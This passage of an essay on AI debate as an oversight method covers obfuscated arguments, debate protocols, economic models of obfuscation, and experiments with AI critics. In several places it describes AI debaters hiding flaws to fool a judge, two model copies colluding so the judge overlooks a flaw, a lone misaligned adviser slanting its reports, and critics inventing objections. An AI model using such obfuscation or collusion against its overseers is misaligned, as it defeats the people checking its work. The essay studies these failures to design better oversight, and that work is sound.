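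If the bank distributes the mortgages at random, each CDO gets about four lemons. About three of the 1,000 CDOs fail, compared with about one if there were no lemons. If the bank instead puts all 4,000 lemons into 100 of the CDOs, 40 in each, about 88 of those fail, and buyers lose about $3.1 million instead of a little over $100,000. The lemons reduced the value of the mortgages by only $2 million. Buyers lose more than that because the bank gets the payments from the good mortgages in each failed CDO, about $29,000 on average.

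Arora and colleagues call the overloaded CDOs a "booby trap". A buyer can see which classes each CDO draws on, and could in principle check every set of 40 classes to see whether its members appear together too often. This would expose the trap even to a buyer who didn't know which classes were lemons, but there are more than 10⁷¹ sets to check. If we draw a line between each class and every CDO that contains it, the trap is a group of classes and a group of CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this a hidden dense subgraph.

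In this small example, a shortcut would find the trap, because two trapped CDOs have about 44 classes in common, while two ordinary ones have about 10. Traps are harder to detect in larger pools, which need a smaller share of lemons to fail. About 30 lemons can put a CDO with 100 mortgages at serious risk, but one with 10,000 mortgages needs only about 300. Arora and colleagues surveyed the known shortcuts and chose large-market traps that all of those shortcuts would miss. They then assumed that no other fast method could tell these traps from random dealing.

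### The size of the loss

Let *N* be the number of classes, *M* the number of CDOs, *D* the number of mortgages in each, and *n* the loss that lemons would cause if the bank sold its mortgages without pooling them. For all-or-nothing CDOs like those in the example, Arora and colleagues found that the loss is roughly:

without a trap: *n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*)

with a trap: *n* × √(*N*/*M*)

With 10,000 classes, 2,500 CDOs and 1,600 mortgages in each, pooling would remove about nine tenths of the loss if the bank dealt fairly, but double it if the bank set a trap. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. The trap does less harm when a CDO loses value gradually instead of all at once, and the loss in that case never exceeds *n*. It does the most harm in CDOs built from other all-or-nothing CDOs, where buyers can lose almost everything.

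Honest sellers suffer too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will pay every seller less. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a seller needs cash and so values a dollar's worth of mortgages at 90 cents. The seller would lose 9 percent of the portfolio's full value by selling nothing. Selling the mortgages unpooled would lose 6.2 percent, because buyers would suspect the mortgages were bad, and selling them through one well-designed CDO would lose only 1 percent. With many CDOs, the loss is 2.3 percent if buyers can check for traps and 8.5 percent if they can't, almost as much as from selling nothing.

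A used-car dealer can offer a warranty, but *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the shorter article, points out that a trustworthy seller of CDOs can't prove that they aren't rigged. An honest debater with a long argument can be in the same position.

### Better contracts and an unproved assumption

One objection is that a better contract would solve the problem. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) showed that the gain from placing lemons almost disappears if the seller must follow a fixed plan for assigning classes to CDOs. The plan is an expander graph, in which any small group of classes reaches nearly as many different CDOs as possible. Suppose each class appears in ten CDOs. Twenty lemon classes could then reach at most 200 CDOs, and if the plan guarantees that they reach 190, at least 180 of those contain only one lemon. The seller can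 still choose which 20 places in the plan to fill with lemons, but no choice concentrates them in a few CDOs.

Mathematicians can build networks that provably contain no dense subgraph, even though it may be infeasible to check an arbitrary network for one. If the seller uses such a network as the plan for distributing the mortgages, buyers only have to confirm that the seller followed it. Zuckerman thinks this is safer than requiring the seller to shuffle the mortgages using, say, a scrambled version of the current time, because the seller could try many different times and use the most profitable result. The plan doesn't remove the loss that lemons would cause if an honest seller spread them at random.

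This remedy is harder to apply to a debate. A bank can arrange its mortgages in any pattern without changing what they are worth, but Alice can't rearrange her argument as freely, because each step depends on others.

Arora and colleagues also considered fining a seller if anyone later found a dense subgraph. But sellers build CDOs under many constraints and may not know whether they have created one by accident, so a buyer who found it through luck or heavy computation could collect the fine from an honest seller. A flaw the seller doesn't know about is the closest their work comes to an obfuscated argument. In their main model, the bank knows exactly where it put the lemons, so an employee could reveal them, whereas in an obfuscated argument possibly nobody on Alice's side can identify the flaw at step 137.

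Another objection is that dense subgraphs may be easier to find than the argument assumes. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes the problem as NP-complete, which would make it one of the hardest in NP. But an NP-complete problem can still be easy in most of the cases people encounter. A commenter, Keith Irwin, added that the paper didn't calculate how long the search would take for real CDOs, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a buyer.

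Barak replied that their assumption concerns the average case, so if it is true, the search is hard for exactly the kind of networks in their model. This assumption is stronger than the usual one that P and NP differ, and *Technical Perspective* acknowledges that it could be false. Barak also agreed that they hadn't studied actual derivatives thoroughly. Market data may not settle the question, because in some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that a seller set a trap even after losing their money.

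Computation can also give one side an advantage when nobody has deliberately hidden a flaw. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, by Braverman and Pasricha, is about options to buy other options. Pricing three layers of options to within about one part in a thousand takes on the order of 10¹⁸ queries, or about 30 years at a billion queries a second. Four layers take about 10²⁴ queries, or 30 million years. Braverman and Pasricha suggest this may help explain why financial firms spend so much on computing.

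### Why the 2018 guarantee needed unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but their theorem depends on perfect play and so needs debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice's first statement wins if she has a good answer to every reply Bob could make, then to every reply he could make to that answer, and so on until the end. If each debater can choose from ten statements per turn, a debate of 20 turns can go 10²⁰ different ways, and a computer exploring a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. It could reuse the same memory for each one, which is why such problems belong to PSPACE despite the time they take.

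In a debate over how many primes lie below a large number, the judge's task can be manageable even when the debaters' is not. Any computer can count the primes below a million. For primes below a number with about 60 digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10³⁰ steps, or about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The judge could still follow the debate, because halving the range until one number is left takes only about 200 rounds. But no real debater could work out the correct total, so the judge would have no honest side to favour.

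Barnes and Christiano extended the theorem to NEXP by letting debaters question earlier copies of each other. NEXP is believed to be an even larger class, and it includes problems whose solutions would be far too long to write out. The extension also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Researchers knew that real debaters would be limited, but they hoped that AI systems could represent huge problems compactly and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

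### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters can run only feasible computations, we can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin supplies a written proof, which may be false, and Arthur checks it with a fast computation that can use random numbers. If a claim is true, some proof will convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and if it is false, every proof will convince him less than one third of the time. Repeating the check 101 times and following the majority brings the risk of error below one in a thousand. NP is the same without the randomness or the errors, so MA is close to what a judge could supervise without any debate.

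If Bob can reliably find the flaw in any false argument of a certain kind, we could run his search on Alice's written argument, with Alice as Merlin and Bob as Arthur. If he can't reliably find the flaws, his failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with enough computing power to check all the steps could skip the debate, have both sides write out their full arguments, and run an AI model trained to imitate a human checker over them.

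Debate can still save a person's time because the machines do the searching, but the whole argument has to be small enough for them to search. Suppose an AI system answers a question in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the hope that Alice could write out the first 1,000 steps and then expand only the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. If one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob may have to ask for all 1,000 expansions, which means writing out the full million steps.

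How much this matters depends on which questions people need answered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that problems in NP and MA may be the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and gives a long but checkable argument that it will work. But Barnes and Christiano think that being confined to MA caused serious trouble in their debates between people, and that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

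A problem that is infeasible in its worst cases may be manageable in ordinary ones, as with dense subgraphs. A reply posted under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that for many tasks, such as finding the best available option, Bob could win if he had more computing power than Alice. Factoring is different because a little extra effort reveals almost nothing until somebody finds a factor. Newer debate protocols are designed to restrict Alice to arguments whose flaws can be found, but they need further assumptions.

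### Information and understanding

Brunnermeier, who co-wrote the work on CDOs, has since drawn a broader distinction between asymmetric information and asymmetric understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole conference of central bankers. Under asymmetric information, one side knows facts that the other doesn't, but both describe the world in the same terms. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can anticipate how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first is systematically wrong.

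His main example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators could see the whole board and knew all the rules, but at first thought the move was a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out why it was good.

People can understand a drug well enough to use it without knowing how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors didn't change how they prescribed it when scientists explained its mechanism in 1971. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent, unlike aspirin, may adapt to what people expect of it. Communication, monitoring and contracts can reduce asymmetric information, but an audit is much less useful if the auditor can't interpret the findings.

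Brunnermeier calls the paper a working outline and its policy ideas speculative, and describes the section connecting asymmetric understanding to economic theory as exploratory. His subject is finance, but the distinction between asymmetric information and asymmetric understanding helps separate two problems in debate. A hidden bank fee is a case of asymmetric information, and disclosing it in plain terms can fix the problem. If Bob can tell from long experience that an argument is wrong, but can't explain why in terms the judge can follow, the problem is closer to asymmetric understanding.

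A flaw that neither Alice nor Bob can find is a different problem, because they are equally ignorant of where it lies. Making either of them disclose everything they know would not reveal it. Brunnermeier similarly observes that two AI traders who can't read each other don't have asymmetric understanding, because neither has the advantage.

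## Debate rules that make the arguer bear the risk of a hidden flaw

When neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw in an argument, the rules of the debate determine who loses. Under the halving procedure, Bob usually loses, because he has to say which half is wrong. Since 2023, computer scientists have designed rules that shift the risk of losing to Alice, who chose the argument and could have chosen one that was easier to check.

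### Writing out the whole argument

In the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice must write out every step in enough detail for a person to check it. Bob reads all the steps and points to one, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. An honest Bob can win even if Alice has unlimited computing power, because he can check the steps one at a time until he finds the false one.

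The main example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars to misplaced commas, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read every contract produced in training would cost far too much. In a debate, the lawyers would read only the passage that Bob disputes.

People often disagree about a single step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She has to predict what share of people would agree that the study has this flaw, say 75 percent. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

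Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee applies only to problems where shifting every prediction by one percentage point moves the probability of the final answer by at most *K* points. The number of human judgments needed then depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 still requires about 20 million judgments, so the result shows that the method can work in principle but does not provide a practical procedure.

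The larger drawback is that the full argument has to be short enough to write down. If Alice instead expands only the steps that Bob disputes, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims to know. In the factoring example, she claims that none of a long list of intervals contains a factor. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same question about the product. If the copy says there is no factor in an interval that Bob knows contains one, it has made a claim it can't support.

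For this to work, Bob must be able to make up problems that look just like the real ones but whose answers he knows, and he can't do this for some problems in cryptography. A reader objected that the copy could say it didn't know. According to the reply posted under the article, that answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were about equally hard, and the researchers had not found a way to make that idea precise.

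### Making the arguer correct the odds

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then must pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

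Suppose the claim is that all 200 steps of the bridge argument are true. In fact exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99.5 percent. These numbers are consistent, because he is saying that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one.

Alice picks a step and says that 99.5 percent is too low. If the judge finds the step true, she gains the difference between 1 and 0.995. If the judge finds it false, she loses 0.995. On average she gains nothing:

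(199/200) × 0.005 − (1/200) × 0.995 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that the probability is too high. She would gain if she knew that step 137 was false, because Bob's 99.5 percent for that step would be much too high. But the protocol assumes that Bob is roughly as capable as Alice, so if she could find the false step, he could too, and he would have given it a low probability.

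Alice can also earn a small payment at the start if her answer to the original question agrees with Bob's estimate. If her argument has a hidden flaw and Bob gives it no chance of being correct, she misses this payment too and ends up with almost nothing. An honest answer backed by a suitable argument would have earned it. Alice therefore loses out under these rules when she can't find the flaw herself, whereas under the halving procedure she won whenever Bob missed it.

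A longer debate repeats this over several rounds. Alice splits the sub-claim she has picked into parts, and Bob estimates the probability of each. His new estimates imply a probability for the sub-claim as a whole, and Alice gains if this probability differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted. The judge is needed only in the last round.

Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth. To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, look for a way Alice could tell these from the truth, correct the probabilities, and repeat. They show that the process ends after a limited number of corrections. But nobody can run this process, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find a good Bob another way.

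The computation that Bob may need also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims. Each extra sub-claim multiplies the proven upper limit on that computation by more than eight, and for ten sub-claims one factor in the formula is already about a billion. In practice, Alice would therefore have to split the 200 steps into only a few groups at a time.

### Why the argument must be stable

The rules also have to let an honest Alice beat a lying Bob. Suppose all 200 steps are true, and Bob again assigns zero to the whole claim and 99.5 percent to each step. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only half a percentage point off on each step. Alice gains 0.005 whichever step she disputes.

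Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't do much to the conclusion. Suppose that each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those changes coincide:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the bridge argument, making one random step false changes each step's answer with probability 1/200, but it always changes the conclusion. So ρ is 200, which means the argument is very unstable.

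The July 2026 version of the paper corrects this definition. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other sub-claims, and this caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each sub-claim's overall probability.

With a stable argument, Bob can't divide a lie into such small errors. If ρ is 4 and he is completely wrong about the conclusion, consistent estimates must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some sub-claim, and Alice can dispute that one. The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ each round. If the last round is worth $1, the round before it is worth 25 cents and the one before that about 6 cents. Eventually, Bob has to start telling the truth or face the judge, and he then loses more than he gained by lying earlier.

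These rules guarantee that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each debate. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because an honest Bob can still keep her from profiting, but it may prevent an honest Alice from winning with a true answer. Developers could at least notice this, because her average payoff would fall below a known level.

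In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Irving acknowledged that the guarantee may fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because Bob might not know what she knows. Barnes wrote there that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had published.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a language model with one billion parameters play Alice and Bob in debates about reading-comprehension questions, while larger models stood in for the judge. The debaters learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, or settled into debates that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what training produces, and they argue that model size doesn't fully explain the failure. However, a model this small is a poor guide to what leading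 models would do. The experiment also departed from the protocol by training Bob to give accurate probabilities instead of to minimise Alice's reward.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses at once if its sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

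In the earlier example of the 99 papers, if Alice falsely claims the support of two thirds of them, at least a sixth of all the papers must be bad ones that she has counted. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, and the chance that it is a bad one is at least:

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

The sensitivity of this argument is 4, the reciprocal of that chance. If she claims only a bare majority of 50, there may be just one bad paper to find, so Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50 and the sensitivity rises to 50.

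For other kinds of argument, Bob has to decide how often to check each sub-claim. He gives each one a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest sum of all the sub-claims' weights that meets this condition. If the errors do overturn the conclusion, and Bob uses the weights with the smallest sum and picks sub-claims in proportion to them, his chance of picking an error is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

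Say that a bridge is safe if a load calculation is correct and most of 99 inspection reports are favourable, and Alice claims that 66 are. One error in the calculation would overturn the conclusion, so the calculation gets a weight of 1. Overturning it through the reports would take 17 errors, so each of the 66 reports gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob should check the calculation in about a fifth of debates and one of the reports in the rest. To work this out, he needs to know how the conclusion depends on its parts, but not where the mistake might be.

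This measure is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate. The bridge argument with 200 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 200 under both definitions.

Claiming a two-thirds majority instead of a bare one helps most when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. Suppose Alice supports her claim with 99 sub-claims, each of those with 99 more, and each of those with another 99, and says that two thirds of each set are true. The bottom level then has about 970,000 claims. Whenever a claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim beneath it, so over three levels a single debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 64. With bare majorities of 50 at each level, the guaranteed chance would be only 1 in 125,000.

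A dishonest Alice may therefore win 63 debates out of 64. To catch her with 95 percent probability, Bob and the judge would have to repeat the debate about 190 times. That is a lot of work, but far less than checking 970,000 claims.

An honest Alice never loses if she can answer the sub-claims correctly and find a way of arguing that stays within the limit. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, which means it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and it holds for each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also expect it to make training more stable.

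They also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the sensitivity is ρ at each of *d* levels, then Bob and the judge together must look up a number of bottom-level answers proportional to ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 58 lookups. Ten lookups could miss a false conclusion, because there is always some set of errors that they would reveal at most 16 percent of the time. The limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks only one step but Bob has to go through all the others.

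The proof treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters can query but not look inside. Li and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could avoid this limit by reading the "code" of human judgment, as some computer science protocols do with ordinary programs. They leave open whether a better protocol could rely on Bob's own ability to solve the problem, or on a weaker change to the black-box assumption.

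### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the judge always gets the last claim right. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred. An honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least once in 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer be good evidence that she had lied. The developers would have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose, which takes more debates.

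Mistakes by the judge may do even more damage during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that existing guarantees assume the debaters already know the judge's standards. In their model, the debaters must learn those standards from verdicts and never see the correct answers. They construct cases where a learner would make 10 mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of 1,000 if the judge got 100 debates wrong. In ordinary learning problems of similar difficulty, where the learner sees the answers, good methods keep the number of mistakes much closer to 100.

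Lechner and colleagues also found cases where competing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, and learning may be easier in real debates. But because such cases exist, a proof that honesty wins doesn't guarantee that training will lead to honesty.

### The price of rejecting fragile arguments

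Under either of the newer protocols, Alice can lose even when she is right. If the sensitivity limit is 4, Bob can defeat her true 200-step argument by pointing out that every step is necessary. Developers could raise the limit to 200, but if she used such arguments at three levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie would fall to 1 in 8 million.

Fragile arguments seem to be a problem in themselves, not just because of how these protocols treat them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can convince a judge without an opponent if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human answers it relies on were wrong. The judge can then check a random sample. If the result depends on every answer, earlier work cited in the paper implies that the judge may have to check them all.

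This also raises the question of how much Bob adds when an argument is robust. He is probably still useful, because Chen and colleagues require everyone to agree on the whole procedure in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose her sub-claims as she goes.

Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional mistakes, but much less against a debater who chooses where to be wrong. If Alice had to report three people's answers on each of the 200 steps, she could misreport two of the three for step 137 and report the other 598 truthfully. By Li and colleagues' measure, the sensitivity of her argument would rise from 200 to 300.

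To get under the limit, she would need a different kind of argument, in which no single piece of evidence matters much, such as one that cites the records of 99 similar bridges. A word limit in training would not have the same effect, because an argument's length does not determine how fragile it is.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if any one judgment is wrong. Mathematical proofs are just as fragile, but computers can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and debate only the rest. They say it is optimistic to hope that every important question will fall neatly into one of these two categories. A bridge design might not, since it combines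 long calculations with judgments about soil and workmanship.

### Reading unclear terms against their drafter

Contract law deals with unclear wording in a similar way, although none of these papers makes the comparison. When a term can reasonably mean two things, a court may choose the meaning that is worse for the side that wrote it. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a version of it to contracts between businesses and consumers.

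Suppose a home insurance policy excludes "flood damage", and a burst water main fills the cellar. If a reasonable reader could take "flood" to mean only rivers and rain, the insurer has to pay, and the policyholder doesn't have to prove that the insurer meant to confuse anyone. Similarly, Bob doesn't have to prove that Alice knows about a flaw, or even that there is one. The insurer could have written "water from any source", and Alice might have found a less sensitive argument. Both rules give the author a reason to do better next time and, unlike product standardisation, let the author decide how.

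Li and colleagues' protocol is the closest match, because the judge can confirm Bob's objection. A court can see that a word has two meanings without knowing which one the insurer meant, and a judge can likewise see that an argument depends on all 200 of its steps without knowing whether any of them is false.

But each of the 200 steps in a fragile argument may have only one possible meaning. The contract rule would apply more directly to the physics debate in which the dishonest debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg". A judge could insist on whichever meaning made the argument fail.

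The penalty is also broader for Alice, who loses the whole debate even if the bridge is safe. The insurer loses one dispute, and the rest of the policy stays in force. An insurer can nearly always find clearer words, but Alice may have no stable argument for a true conclusion, in which case the penalty can't improve her argument.

Insurers can respond to the contract rule by writing longer and more precise policies. The rule may then reduce ambiguity but leave customers with policies that take more time to read and check. Alice can't satisfy the sensitivity limit by writing a longer and more precise argument, because every necessary step she adds makes it more sensitive.

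Courts usually turn to *contra proferentem* only when other ways of settling the meaning have failed, and they give it less weight when lawyers for both sides negotiated the wording. The sensitivity limit stays the same however capable the opponent is, because even a Bob who is as able as Alice may be unable to find the flaw. Sending the mathematical steps to a proof checker would bring the rule closer to court practice, because the limit would apply only to steps that nobody could settle by other means.

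## Whether an opposing debater behaves like a rival firm

Economists attribute much obfuscation to rival sellers, who earn more by leaving buyers confused. A debate also has a rival, Bob, whose role is to attack Alice's argument. If he behaved like a second bank or hotel, the economists' pessimism about competition would apply to debate too. But he differs from a rival firm in several ways, some of which make obfuscation less likely and others more likely. The economists didn't draw this comparison, so any predictions about debate have to be inferred from their models.

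### Who gains from a confused judge

In the market with two sellers and 300 buyers, obfuscation roughly tripled both sellers' profits. Debaters can't both gain like this, because debate is zero-sum. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If Alice confuses the judge so badly that the judge tosses a coin, each debater gets 0.5 on average. Bob could have had 1 by pointing to the false step in Alice's argument, so he loses the 0.5 that she gains.

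Each of the three banks that hid a $25 fee earned more by keeping quiet than by exposing the others. But in a debate, Bob gets no share of what Alice gains from a trick, so he has no reason to keep quiet about it. We should therefore expect debaters to expose each other's tricks, provided they can find them.

In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts studied whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker can verify what they report. They found that competition is generally not enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, one condition for full disclosure is that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

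The banks don't meet this condition, because none of them wants customers to know about the fee. A debate meets it whenever one debater defends the correct answer. The condition fails if both defend the same wrong answer, which the rules allow. It could also fail if the debaters cared about something besides winning. For example, two copies of a model that both wanted the bridge built would gain if the judge overlooked step 137, so they would behave much more like the banks.

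Even perfectly opposed interests don't help if Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. When Alice is right, they also give Bob an incentive to persuade the judge of a flaw that doesn't exist, because he can't win any other way.

### A lone seller and a lone adviser

Ellison and Wolitzky note that a monopolist has no incentive to obfuscate in any version of their model, and they call obfuscation "a consequence of competition". Removing a firm's rival ends the obfuscation but leaves the price high, because a monopolist can openly charge $100 to customers who know the product is worth $100.

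A lone AI adviser is different, because the judge doesn't know how reliable its advice is. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge design has a 30 percent chance of being safe, and approves any design that is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The adviser knows whether each design is safe but wants every design approved. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model, the adviser commits to a rule for what to report, and the engineer knows the rule.

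The adviser does best by recommending every safe design and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. A recommended design is then exactly 50 percent likely to be safe, so the engineer approves it. The engineer approves 60 percent of all designs and makes the right decision 70 percent of the time, which is no better than rejecting every design without asking for advice. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of model to examine how much a user can still gain from a single misaligned adviser.

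The engineer in this example reasons perfectly, but real people also have to find the relevant evidence, and a lone adviser can make that harder. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in this position. It cites experiments by Michael and colleagues with human advisers, in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

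In Ellison and Wolitzky's market, a second seller gives the first a reason to obfuscate, but a capable second debater has the opposite effect in a debate.

### Buyers who leave and buyers who know

Buyers limit obfuscation by staying home when shopping would take too long. A judge in a training run has to pick a winner every time, so Alice can make her argument longer without losing her audience. This difference makes obfuscation more likely in a debate than in a market.

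The designers could also let the judge walk away, by discarding verdicts that the judge isn't sure about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues asked human judges how confident they were after reading a debate. The judges were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, and 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But keeping only those high-confidence verdicts meant discarding nearly three quarters of the total. Discarding verdicts would also change what training rewards, since a dishonest debater would then need to make judges confident as well as wrong.

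In the two-seller market, buyers who can see both prices for free also protect other buyers, because the average price falls when there are more of them. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models in which "savvy" consumers improve the deals available to everyone. It also covers the opposite case, in which less savvy consumers pay for everyone else's generous deals, as the naive hotel guests paid for cheap rooms.

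Well-informed buyers can protect uninformed ones because a seller has to offer everyone the same price. A judge who decides a debate alone lacks this protection, but designers can imitate it by sending some debates to experts without telling the debaters which ones. Suppose a trick always fools the ordinary judge and never fools an expert, and experts decide 5 percent of debates. A debater who gains 1 each time the trick works will stop using it only if the penalty for being caught is more than 19. Informed buyers can't impose such a penalty on a seller because they can only shop elsewhere. The scheme also doesn't help with flaws that the experts can't find.

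### Rewards that somebody chooses

The designer of a debate sets the debaters' rewards, whereas a market regulator can ban a fee or require a standard price format but doesn't usually decide what each firm earns. If fragile arguments win too often, the designer can make them lose and retrain the debaters. An equilibrium in an economic model is therefore a forecast for one set of rewards, which the designer can change.

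But the designer can reward only what the judge or some other test can measure. Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. One task required a list of dates that included both the first and last days, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A critic who expected this could truthfully argue that a sensible program would fail the test.

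An automated review found at least one problem in 57 percent of the tasks. Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests do more damage in a debate than when a single adviser defends an answer, because only a debate rewards someone for exploiting them. Bob's incentive to expose Alice is useful only if the rewards reflect what the designer wants to know.

### What critics did for AI judges

Elasky and colleagues ran their main experiments on tasks that a computer could mark reliably. These were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In each pairing, the stronger model defended its answer to the weaker judge, either alone or with a copy of itself acting as critic.

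The critic could agree with the answer, so both sides could win. The experiments therefore test whether an independent check helps a judge, not whether two debaters with opposed rewards do.

| Stronger model and judge | Judge's errors, adviser alone | Judge's errors, with critic | Wrong answers the critic accepted | Correct answers the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 19.2% | 8.3% | 22% | 1% |
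| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 30.3% | 19.3% | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 19.5% | 12.1% | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 18.1% | 16.9% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 23.6% | 22.4% | 37% | 16% |

The Opus critic accepted about half of the wrong answers but still helped, because it was better than its judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic accepted a similar share and didn't help, because its judge was already about as good as the critic at telling them apart. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as large as the debaters, most of the critic's benefit disappeared. The larger judge did much better than the Qwen judge with an adviser alone, but about the same with a critic.

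The judge also has to check what the critic says. In one programming debate, the critic argued that the program accepted impossible inputs, and the judge confirmed this with a test that neither side had run. In another, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero, but the gpt-oss judge mistakenly concluded that the program had a special case for zero and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. Elasky and colleagues had another AI model review correct verdicts. Among those reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82 percent of cases with an adviser alone and in only 31 percent with a critic.

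Critics rarely invented objections to logic puzzle answers, but they did so more often with code, where the weakest critic rejected about one correct program in six. Some also refused to back down. One critic misread a 6 in a correct answer as a 7 and repeated the mistake even after the other side quoted the row back. Nobody had trained these critics to win, so the figures don't show how often a critic would invent flaws if rewarded for doing so.

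A smaller experiment more closely resembled competition between rival firms. Two advisers each solved the same programming problem and defended their own answer without seeing the other's work. Compared with having one adviser, the judge was no better at assessing answers with the larger pair of Qwen models, and worse with the smaller pair. These preliminary results suggest that a second adviser helps when it examines the first one's answer, and not just because it offers an alternative.

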